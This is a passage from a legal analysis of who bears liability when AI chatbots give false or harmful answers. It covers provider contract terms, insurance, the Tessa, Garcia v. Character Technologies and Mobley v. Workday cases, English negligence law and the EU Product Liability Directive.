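None of these clauses reduces what the deployer owes the misled customer, who never agreed to them. She generally cannot enforce them either, so if the broadband company fails to display the warning that Anthropic requires, that is a matter between the two companies. The provider's terms can still affect her if the deployer copies them into its own, though consumer law limits this.

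Many deployers have no contract with the model's provider because they buy a finished chatbot from an integrator. Some software firms pass the provider's warning on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause that binds a software firm's customers to Anthropic's terms and repeats Anthropic's statement about unreliable facts. IPsoft, which sells software for automating customer service, disclaims accuracy in its terms for AI features and also excludes claims that the output infringes intellectual property. A deployer that signs such terms gets less protection than it would by renting a model directly, even if the integrator has an indemnity from the provider.

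### A $2 million mistake

Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for a model. For six weeks, its chatbot tells customers they can return products within a year, although the real limit is 30 days. The retailer decides to honour the answer. It pays $1.6 million in refunds, spends $150,000 on staff and lawyers, and loses $250,000 in profits from customers who leave because of the confusion. Its total loss is $2 million.

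Under the standard terms, the retailer probably recovers nothing, because the provider never promised accurate answers. The liability cap matters only if there is a breach.

Suppose the retailer had negotiated a promise that the chatbot would state its refund policy correctly. The exclusion of lost profits would remove $250,000 from the claim. The provider would argue that the refunds were an indirect loss too, and that the retailer didn't have to pay all of them. Even if the retailer won on both points, the cap would reduce its $1.75 million claim to $60,000.

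| Contract | Most the retailer could recover | Loss it keeps |
|---|---:|---:|
| No promise of accuracy | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Promise, 12-month cap, after three monthly payments | $15,000 | $1,985,000 |
| Promise, 12-month cap, after a full year | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Promise, cap of three years' fees | $180,000 | $1,820,000 |
| Promise, no cap, lost profits excluded | $1,750,000 | $250,000 |

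The cap counts only what the deployer paid in the previous 12 months, which explains the second row. A new customer on monthly billing therefore has the least protection when its chatbot is least tested.

Even the $60,000 may not be worth pursuing. If the retailer has a one in four chance of winning, its claim is worth $15,000 on average, and an arbitration with technical experts could easily cost more than that. But OpenAI's cap does not apply if the retailer can prove gross negligence, for example by showing that the provider knew an update had broken the model and concealed it. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though their cap applies only as far as the law permits.

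The retailer could also end up paying more than $2 million. If some of its customers sued the provider and the deployer's indemnity applied, the retailer would have to pay the provider's legal costs and damages on top of its own loss.

### What surveys show and what large buyers get

The four large providers offer more generous terms than many smaller ones. A March 2025 analysis by Stanford's CodeX centre, based on data from the contract-rating company TermScout, found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33 percent offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17 percent promised that the product would match its documentation. The contracts in TermScout's database may not represent the whole market, but a deployer that buys from a small chatbot firm may not get terms as good as OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

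Large buyers can sometimes change the standard terms, though most negotiated contracts are confidential. One public example is the agreement for OpenAI's services that the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved on 30 April 2026. It removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, and the liability cap no longer applies to fraud or to deaths and injuries caused by negligence. An agency also gets a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service the agency has paid for.

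The agency is still solely responsible for evaluating the output, including for accuracy, and the twelve-month cap still applies to ordinary financial losses. If an agency's chatbot gave a business wrong advice about a grant, the agency would find it no easier than the retailer to recover the cost.

The missing indemnity is also weaker evidence of bargaining power than it seems, because federal law generally prohibits agencies from promising to pay unlimited sums, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the clause. A private company cannot use that argument, but it can point out that OpenAI will do business without the indemnity.

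Lawyers for large private buyers commonly ask for a higher liability cap for particular risks, most often data breaches. For a public chatbot, the deployer may benefit more from negotiating a model version fixed by date, early access to its replacement and help with investigating errors. These cost the provider less than a promise of accuracy, and they let the deployer prevent some losses it could never recover.

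### Tessa

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Researchers had designed Tessa to help prevent eating disorders by giving prewritten replies, and a company called Cass operated it. In late May, shortly before NEDA was due to close its helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell published screenshots in which Tessa gave advice on losing weight and counting calories, which can be dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took the chatbot offline within about a day.

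That June, NPR reported that Cass had added a question-and-answer feature using generative AI during a 2022 upgrade. Michiel Rauws, who ran Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told the association about the change, and that the association would not have approved it.

Both statements could be true, because a contract may allow the vendor to upgrade its software without requiring it to describe each upgrade. Microsoft's right to make commercially reasonable changes is an example. OpenAI's duty to give notice of updates that reduce functionality might not have helped NEDA either, because this update added a feature.

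NEDA had received an earlier warning. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organization sent it screenshots in which Tessa recommended "healthy" snacks, and NEDA passed them on. Rauws told NPR that this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, one of the researchers who designed Tessa, said her team had not written it. This disagreement over the text's origin is a good reason to require the vendor to keep a dated record of every change.

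NEDA had to answer to the public because the chatbot was on its website. No lawsuit over Tessa appears to have followed, so no court decided how much responsibility belonged to Cass.

A better contract would have required Cass to get NEDA's written consent before replacing prewritten replies with generated ones. NEDA could then have insisted on testing the new version with questions about dieting, which any specialist in eating disorders would have thought to ask. Cass would have had to keep running the old version until NEDA was satisfied.

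The contract could also have made Cass pay for any harm caused by an unapproved change. A cap of twelve months' fees would make such a promise nearly worthless if a user became seriously ill. But removing the cap helps only if the vendor can pay, so a deployer in this position should also require the vendor to carry insurance.

### What insurance covers

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' fabricated answers. Insurers do so partly because ordinary business insurance was never meant for such losses. A general liability policy in the United States typically covers injuries, property damage and a few other wrongs, such as defamation, but not refunds like the retailer's $1.6 million.

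Some insurers are now removing generative AI from these policies as well. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for injuries, property damage and defamation. A narrower one removes cover for defamation and similar wrongs but not for injuries. A company whose chatbot falsely called a competitor a scam would lose cover under either exclusion. An organization in NEDA's position would still be covered for a user's injury under the narrower one.

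Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, suits claims over false information better because it covers financial losses. But it usually applies only to a business's professional services. An adviser whose chatbot gives bad tax advice has a much stronger claim under it than a retailer whose chatbot misstates its own refund policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion that would remove this cover too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators to allow AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them at the time.

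Other insurers see a market in the losses these exclusions leave uncovered. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for losses from underperforming AI. According to the Financial Times, the policy pays if a system does worse than it did in an initial assessment, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. This suits a deployer that tests its chatbot regularly and worries that the provider will change the model without notice. It might not help the retailer, because a chatbot that has been wrong about refunds since launch has not become worse.

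A deployer can also lose its insurance cover by admitting fault or paying anyone without the insurer's consent, which liability policies commonly require. For example, an insurer may refuse to reimburse a retailer that quickly refunds every customer to protect its reputation.

An insurer that pays the deployer normally takes over the deployer's claim against the provider, but the provider's terms still limit that claim because they cap liability and don't promise accuracy. The insurer therefore has little prospect of recovering its money and has to charge a higher premium.

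### Could providers accept more of the loss?

Providers have good reason to refuse general liability for false answers. They charge by the amount of text a model processes, so a recipe app and a retailer answering refund questions pay the same rate despite their different risks. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for the model and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $2 million, its expected annual loss is $20,000, or a third of the fee. At 3 percent, the expected loss equals the whole fee. If the provider covered this risk at a uniform price, the recipe app would be helping to pay for the retailer's insurance.

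The provider also knows little about how likely a loss is. To find out, it would have to study the deployer's prompts, documents and conversations, which many deployers do not want. OpenAI promises to use this content only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Because thousands of deployers use the same model, one bad update could cause many losses at once. If 1,000 deployers lost $200,000 each and the provider covered these losses, it would owe $200 million.

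Deployers can reply that only the provider can repair the model, and that it has less reason to do so if it never pays for errors. The provider risks losing customers, but only if they can tell that the model was at fault, and they often can't tell from a single false answer.

The providers' objections are much weaker for losses that follow an unannounced change to a dated model version, or a defect that the provider knew about and did not disclose. A provider can announce changes and disclose known defects without knowing what the deployer sells.

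A provider could offer a limited guarantee for these cases without pricing every use. For example, it could promise up to $500,000 to a deployer that showed, with the same test questions before and after, that a change to a dated version had caused its loss. If one deployer in 200 proved such a loss each year, the guarantee would cost at most $2,500 per deployer on average, about 4 percent of the retailer's annual fee. None of the four providers' standard terms include a guarantee like this. Unless a statute gives it a right of recourse, a small deployer has to rely on its own tests and insurance.

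## Claims against the model supplier in American and English law

Under the standard contracts, a deployer has almost no claim against the provider for a false answer. The provider might still be liable in negligence or product liability, because neither depends on a contract. The injured person could sue the provider directly, or a deployer that has already paid the injured person could seek a contribution from the provider. Two American lawsuits have tested such claims against technology suppliers, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has set out how English courts would probably treat them.

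### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He grew strongly attached to one of them and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all her claims to proceed.

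The defendants had asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. At that stage, an American court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore does not establish what Google did.

According to the complaint, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, developed a language model called LaMDA while they were engineers at Google. In 2021, Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two left to start their own company. Google supplied that company with cloud computing from 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both founders.

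Character Technologies built its own model and offered it to the public, so it was both provider and deployer. Google was the alleged source of the technology used to build the model.

### Google as the maker of a component

In Florida, the maker of a component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. Otherwise, the claimant must show that the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm.

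Google argued that the complaint did not identify any Google component in the app. Conway agreed that merely using technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public would not be enough. She cited an earlier case in which a generic drug maker had copied a brand-name drug's label, and the court refused to treat the label as a component supplied by the brand-name company.

But Garcia also alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design. She said the app would not have been a product without Google's specialised chips. Conway thought this involvement was enough to support the claim that Google had taken part in integrating the model into the app. Garcia alleged that the model was defective because it imitated a human being, and that this led Sewell to read too much into its words.

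The point about the chips is weak. Every chatbot needs computing power, but the company that supplies it may have no say in how the chatbot behaves. Conway cited a case in which a firm designed car seats with the carmaker, and the court still found no substantial participation. The allegation that the model originated at Google is a better reason, but Garcia would have had to prove it at trial. A Google spokesperson denied it in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, saying that the company had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

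*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, describes how Character AI, a Google customer, was developed inside Google, left it and then partly returned.

### What this would mean for a rented model

An ordinary provider rents out the model itself, so a claimant could easily show that the provider had supplied a component. Substantial participation would be harder to show if the deployer had signed up online and written its own prompt. A provider whose engineers had helped adapt the model for the deployer would be more exposed to liability.

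The claimant would not need to show that the supplier participated if the model itself was defective, but she would have to explain how a sound model would have behaved. This would not be very difficult if a chatbot had encouraged a vulnerable child to hurt himself. It is harder when the complaint is that a model sometimes gets facts wrong, because every language model does.

Conway also had to decide whether the app was a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas, information or words as products, and one had refused to do so for the text and pictures of the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the chatbots' human mannerisms, but that product liability did not cover claims about the ideas or expressions in the app.

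This distinction would be a serious obstacle for a customer misled by a chatbot about a refund, because the fault lies in what the answer said. She could argue that the design was at fault, perhaps because the chatbot could not pass unclear questions to an employee, but the deployer usually makes that choice. Her claim would probably fail anyway, because product liability generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law.

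Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting the app's maker. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services do not count. Conway found the claim sufficient because Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of its models and that Google had tailored its services specifically to the app's maker. She contrasted this with a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter, where terrorists had used the platform in the same way as everyone else.

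A provider that sells the same model to thousands of deployers on standard terms looks more like Twitter. Its defense would be weaker if it had configured a chatbot for one deployer, knowing that the prompt contained instructions to deceive customers.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the chatbot's output was speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway was "not prepared" to accept this so early in the case, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. A better version of the argument might persuade another court, but it would do little to help a company whose chatbot misstated a price, because the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech.

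Garcia settled with all the remaining defendants, including Google, before any jury heard the case, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 reported by CNN's Clare Duffy. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, with good cause, reopen it.

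The settlement is poor evidence that Google would have lost, since a company has many reasons to avoid a trial over a child's death. Conway's ruling is a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts can disagree with it.

### Workday as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, Derek Mobley sued a software supplier but not its customers. Mobley is a Black man over forty with a disability. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's screening software and got none of them. The rejections often came within minutes.

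American laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers, and they define an employer to include an employer's agent. Mobley had not applied for a job at Workday, but in 2024 a federal court in California accepted that Workday could plausibly be an employer's agent. According to Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed*, the court reasoned that employers might have delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates. It mattered how much of the decision-making the software did. An employer that sorts applications in a spreadsheet still makes the decisions itself, so the spreadsheet's maker would not be its agent.

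The federal agency that enforces these laws supported Mobley's theory. The court also wanted to avoid a loophole, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Suppose a vendor secretly programmed its software to reject older applicants. The employers could say they had not intended to discriminate, and the vendor could say it was not an employer. If the vendor counts as the employers' agent, the applicants can sue it.

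The agent here is Workday, a company with assets. Calling a chatbot an agent is difficult because it means treating software as a person, and the court did not have to do that.

Although the case began in 2023, it is still at an early stage. In May 2025, the court gave preliminary permission for a collective action over age discrimination (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging liability for AI-driven hiring tools*). Applicants aged 40 and over had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a notice from the claimants' lawyers (Wiggins Childs, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, 2026).

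Workday has tried to narrow the case. HR Dive reports that in January 2026 the company argued that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group even if nobody intended them to. Two federal appeals courts have read the statute that way, but their rulings do not bind courts in California. Heather Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March on parts of the complaint did little and that the case continues.

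Mobley and the other claimants filed a new version of the complaint later that month. On 2 July, Fellows (2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*) reported that Judge Rita Lin had largely rejected Workday's request to dismiss parts of it. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the ruling mostly concerned procedure. It did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

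### A misquoted policy in an American court

Workday's possible liability depends on statutes that expressly cover agents, but the law of negligent misrepresentation has no such provision. A misled customer could argue that the firm running a company's chatbot acts as the company's agent, and that an agent is liable for its own wrongs. She would still have to show that the firm owed her a duty of care.

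The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits that duty. Someone who carelessly supplies false information for use in business transactions is liable only to the people they mean to inform, or to a limited group they know their client means to inform. An integrator hired to answer a broadband company's customers could be liable under this rule, because it knows who will rely on the answers. The provider of the underlying model knows much less about those customers.

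Tom Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few cases about AI liability have reached the courts. Neither Whittaker nor A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a detailed commentary on English law, mentions a case in which a court made a provider pay for an error by a deployer's chatbot. Arbitration clauses and the small sums at stake may partly explain why there are so few cases.

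### The duty of care in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its July statement after a consultation in January and February 2026. Six barristers wrote the statement with help from an expert group that included Whittaker. It is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. The taskforce itself warns that nobody should rely on the statement as "relevant to any particular circumstances", the law firm Mills & Reeve notes.

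Whittaker lists several subjects that the statement leaves out, including public authorities' use of AI and the formation of contracts. The statement therefore does not cover wrong advice from a city's chatbot or whether a chatbot's offer binds a company.

The taskforce expects contracts to decide most disputes between the companies in a supply chain. Where there is no contract, the injured person will usually have to prove negligence, starting with a duty of care. A&O Shearman describe how that duty becomes less likely further up the chain:

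| Party | Would it owe the injured person a duty of care? |
|---|---|
| Professional who uses an AI tool | Yes, if the same work without AI would create one. A radiologist owes it to the patient either way. |
| Maker of a specialised application | Possibly, if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful |
| Maker of a general-purpose model | Unlikely, if the harm came from an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use |

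The taskforce's reason for the last row is that a general-purpose model has an extremely wide range of uses, so a claimant may struggle to show that the model's maker should have foreseen a particular one.

That reason does not protect providers very well when the use is customer service. Answering customers' questions is one of the most obvious uses of a language model, and OpenAI's published rules include the example of a car dealer's chatbot, so a provider could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a chatbot answering questions about refunds.

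The provider has a better defence when the customer has lost only money. English courts generally allow negligence claims for purely financial losses only if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who had bought shares in reliance on the audited accounts, although it was foreseeable that investors would read them. Unlike the auditors, who had checked the accounts, a model's provider has seen neither the broadband company's terms nor the answer its customer received. The limit on claims for financial loss would not affect a patient physically injured by a chatbot's medical advice.

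The taskforce also suggests that a company may be more likely to take on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman trace this to a bitcoin case in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that software developers owed duties to the currency's owners because they corrected errors in the code. The suggestion could matter to model providers, which update their models often.

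It seems to give developers a reason not to fix anything. A&O Shearman think the danger of leaving a fault in place would probably outweigh that incentive. If a court found a duty anyway, failing to release an update could be the breach, and the fault would probably have harmed more people.

### Misuse and dangerous models

Sometimes the deployer deliberately misuses the model, as the Shanghai court found in the AlienChat case. English law does not usually make one company liable for another's wrongdoing, but it can if the first company created a source of danger. The taskforce thinks it is "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for releasing a model without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm its misuse could cause. It expects such cases to be rare, and the more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer,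 who knows some buyers will commit crimes.

A&O Shearman doubt the comparison with selling a knife, because misuse of a model can do far more serious and widespread harm. They also point out that English courts have been willing to consider ambitious claims of this kind. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker had created a source of danger by selling a ship for scrap when it knew that workers in Bangladesh would probably dismantle it in dangerous conditions. A provider that kept supplying a deployer that it knew had a long record of unlawful use would be closer to that shipbroker than to a shop that sells knives to strangers.

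According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This would affect chatbots that can cancel contracts or issue refunds by themselves. However, A&O Shearman report that the taskforce also expects courts to struggle to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless the law develops further. The developer may be the most sensible defendant in such a case, but existing negligence rules were written for situations where somebody made a more specific decision.

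### Who made the false statement?

The taskforce expects courts to attribute a chatbot's false statements to the company that uses it to serve customers. It thinks the developers of the model and of any application built on it are probably not making statements to the chatbot's users. An integrator would therefore be less likely to be liable in England than the American rule on limited groups suggests.

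A supplier may still imply claims about how it developed and tested a tool, or about the tool's accuracy. These could be more useful to a deployer than to its customers. Suppose the broadband company chose a model because the provider advertised that it had passed a test on refund questions, but nobody had run the test. The company could sue over the false statement, subject to any exclusions in its contract.

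For defamation, the taskforce's final statement would treat anyone who participated in or authorised publication as a publisher. Mishcon de Reya explain that this replaced the draft's distinction between creating defamatory material and merely distributing it. Deliberately using AI to publish statements still points towards liability, and that description fits most deployers better than their providers. Whittaker adds that several common defences will not be available for a wholly AI-generated statement that no human reviewed.

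### The missing state of mind

Mary Young argues in *When chatbots mislead* (2026) that the traditional law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI challenges both. Young was writing about the draft statement, but the final version does not remove the difficulty.

The problem is most obvious in deceit, because nobody intends a hallucination. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks people must have been sufficiently involved in setting the chatbot's parameters or goals, or in deploying it, but need not have reviewed the particular output. The provider would be an even less likely defendant than the deployer.

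A negligence claim seems not to depend on what anyone believed, because a court can look for carelessness in design and testing. Belief does matter under England's Misrepresentation Act 1967. A company that persuades someone to sign a contract with a false statement must normally pay damages unless it proves that it reasonably believed the statement. Suppose a new customer signs a two-year broadband contract because the company's chatbot says she can leave at any time without paying. Nobody at the company knew about this answer, so nobody believed it.

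Read literally, the Act would deny the company this defence however carefully it had tested the chatbot. A court might instead ask whether the company reasonably believed its chatbot was reliable, but that is not the Act's test. The provider would not be liable under this rule in either case, because the customer's contract is with the broadband company.

### Can the deployer recover what it paid?

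The taskforce gives the example of a hospital trust in the National Health Service that uses a company's diagnostic tool. Hospitals owe their patients a non-delegable duty, so the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took every reasonable precaution. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Under that Act, a company that has paid for damage can recover a fair share from anyone else liable to the victim for the same damage. The trust can therefore succeed only if the developer was also liable to the patient. Such liability is plausible for a specialised medical tool whose maker should have known about a hidden fault.

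The broadband company is much less likely to recover a contribution. Suppose it pays the misled customer €240, and the court attributes a quarter of the problem to the provider's model. The company might recover €60 if the provider owed the customer a duty of care. If the provider had no duty to her, the company recovers nothing under the Act, however bad the model was. American contribution statutes generally have a similar condition. The English Act also lets contracts exclude contribution, so the provider's terms could defeat an otherwise valid claim.

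The deployer may have an additional problem if it paid the customer because its chatbot's answer became part of their contract. The provider was not a party to that contract, so it did not break it. The deployer would have to show that the provider was liable to the customer for the same loss on some other ground.

Proof would be easier in some respects. The taskforce thinks that a court could draw conclusions against a defendant whose failure to keep records made the cause uncertain, and that experiments with different inputs or safeguards could help show the cause. Mishcon de Reya also say that if several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, a claimant may not have to prove that any single breach was necessary for it. This could help where poor retrieval, a badly written prompt and a faulty model all played a part, but only against a provider that owed a duty.

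A deployer's own conduct can also reduce its claim, for example if it ignored the supplier's warnings or did nothing after errors first appeared. A company that kept its chatbot running for a month after the first complaint would struggle to blame the supplier for that month's losses.

### Does English law protect providers too much?

The taskforce concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI, but two parliamentary committees are less satisfied. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have less power and fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. In November, the Business, Innovation,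 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed liability and redress among the gaps in AI regulation.

The taskforce was describing how courts would apply existing law, so it could be right even if that law is unfair to deployers. The human rights committee's principle would not move every loss to the provider. Only the provider can correct a fault in the model's training, but the broadband company is best able to keep its price list up to date. A&O Shearman call the firms between the model's maker and the customer the "squeezed middle", because those firms may be unable to pass back liability that they cannot exclude in their own contracts.

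Parliament could change part of this by extending strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software supplied on its own. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation considers how the rules should apply to digital products. It proposes restarting the long-stop period, after which a producer can no longer be sued, whenever the producer substantially modifies the product. A provider that regularly made major changes to its model could then be sued for much longer. The broadband customer would still have no claim under the Act, because her loss is purely financial.

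## European Union law: the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective chatbot even if it took all reasonable care. In England, the Law Commission is still considering how product liability should treat software.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, which would have left products launched that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved the cutoff one day earlier.

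Chatbots launched earlier stay under the old rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. A substantial update can bring an older chatbot under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

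Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four countries have therefore finished, and probably a few more, since the Dutch and Slovak parliaments were already considering bills in the summer.

The delays matter because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. An injured Austrian could not rely on it directly against a clinic. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that was not enough, the victim might have a claim against the state.

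### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Suppose a German clinic launches a chatbot in January 2027. The clinic commissioned it from an integrator, which built it using an American provider's model. A patient with rheumatoid arthritis asks how often to take methotrexate, which such patients normally take once a week. The chatbot tells her to take it daily, and she becomes seriously ill.

The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat software as a product even when customers only use it over the internet, but they exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The clinic could argue that information, not software, harmed its patient.

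It could cite the *Krone* case of 2021, decided under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not in the printed paper.

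A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software's function is to produce answers. According to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution", which is a fairly good description of a model turning a patient's question into a dangerous instruction. The blog KI-Codex likewise suggests that AI output is not itself a product but can be a symptom of defective software. This seems the better reading, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on it. The clinic's argument would be stronger if the chatbot had accurately copied a misprint from a leaflet, since the software would then have worked properly.

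A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its presentation, its foreseeable use and the people it is meant for. Patients can reasonably expect a clinic's chatbot not to recommend a dangerous dose. A notice that AI makes mistakes would not be enough to avoid liability because, according to the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The clinic also could not rely on the model's unpredictability as a defence, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

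Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Model providers would find it hard to use this defence for hallucinations, since they warn about hallucinations in their own documents. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, while Germany keeps it for most products.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

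The directive defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. The clinic had the chatbot made, so it is a manufacturer even if none of its staff can program. The integrator is also a manufacturer because it developed the chatbot.

A clinic that subscribes to a finished chatbot and adds its logo is harder to classify. Patients may well assume that the clinic made the chatbot, but a "provided by" notice naming the vendor in the chat window would weaken that impression. Januschewsky thinks merely using AI internally does not make a business a manufacturer, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The adviser remains liable for errors in the letters under the ordinary rules.

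Charging patients nothing does not exempt a public hospital from the directive. The directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and its recitals include products made for a publicly funded service.

The provider's model is a component of the chatbot. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a component is liable if the component is defective, makes the whole product defective, and was integrated into the product within the control of the product's manufacturer. The last condition is met because the clinic agreed to the use of the model. Unlike claimants in some American component cases, the patient does not have to show that the provider took part in designing the chatbot.

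She does have to show that the model itself was defective, which could be difficult because people may expect less safety from a model sold for thousands of purposes than from a chatbot on a clinic's website. A court could find the clinic's chatbot defective because it gave dosage advice without a safeguard, yet find no defect in the model.

The provider also has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the component's manufacturer. A system prompt is a set of instructions, but it fits better under design because the clinic gives it to the model, not to the company that made the model. The provider could probably use the defence if the clinic's prompt required a definite dose in every answer and forbade referrals to a doctor, but the defence should fail if the prompt prohibited dosage advice and the model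 gave it anyway.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product's launch. It cannot do so when the defect comes from a software update within its control. If the model was safe in January and an update in April introduced the error, the provider can still be liable. The clinic can be liable too if it accepted automatic updates when it chose the model.

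### When a prompt makes the deployer a manufacturer

A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no test for substantial modification, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

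A system prompt could substantially modify a product. Suppose a vendor sells clinics a chatbot for booking appointments, and one clinic rewrites the prompt so that the chatbot also advises on medication. This changes the chatbot's purpose and creates a new danger of overdoses. The clinic should not be able to argue that the vendor kept control just by providing a box for custom instructions, because under the recitals a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible. A prompt that only changes the chatbot's tone or adds the clinic's opening hours would not count as a substantial modification.

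The clinic would still have a defence if it proved that the error came from a part of the product that its change had not affected. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but much harder to apply to a language model, because a prompt can influence every answer.

### How the patient can prove her case

The patient must prove the defect, her injury and the connection between them, but the law helps her in two ways. First, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For a chatbot, this could include the prompt, the retrieved passages, the conversation log and the test results. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary. It may also require the defendant to compile new documents and present the evidence in an understandable form. Reed Smith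 notes that court-ordered disclosure is a major change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's documents.

The directive also contains several presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | the product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | the product was defective |
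| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | the product was defective |
| The product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | the defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | the defect, the causal link or both |

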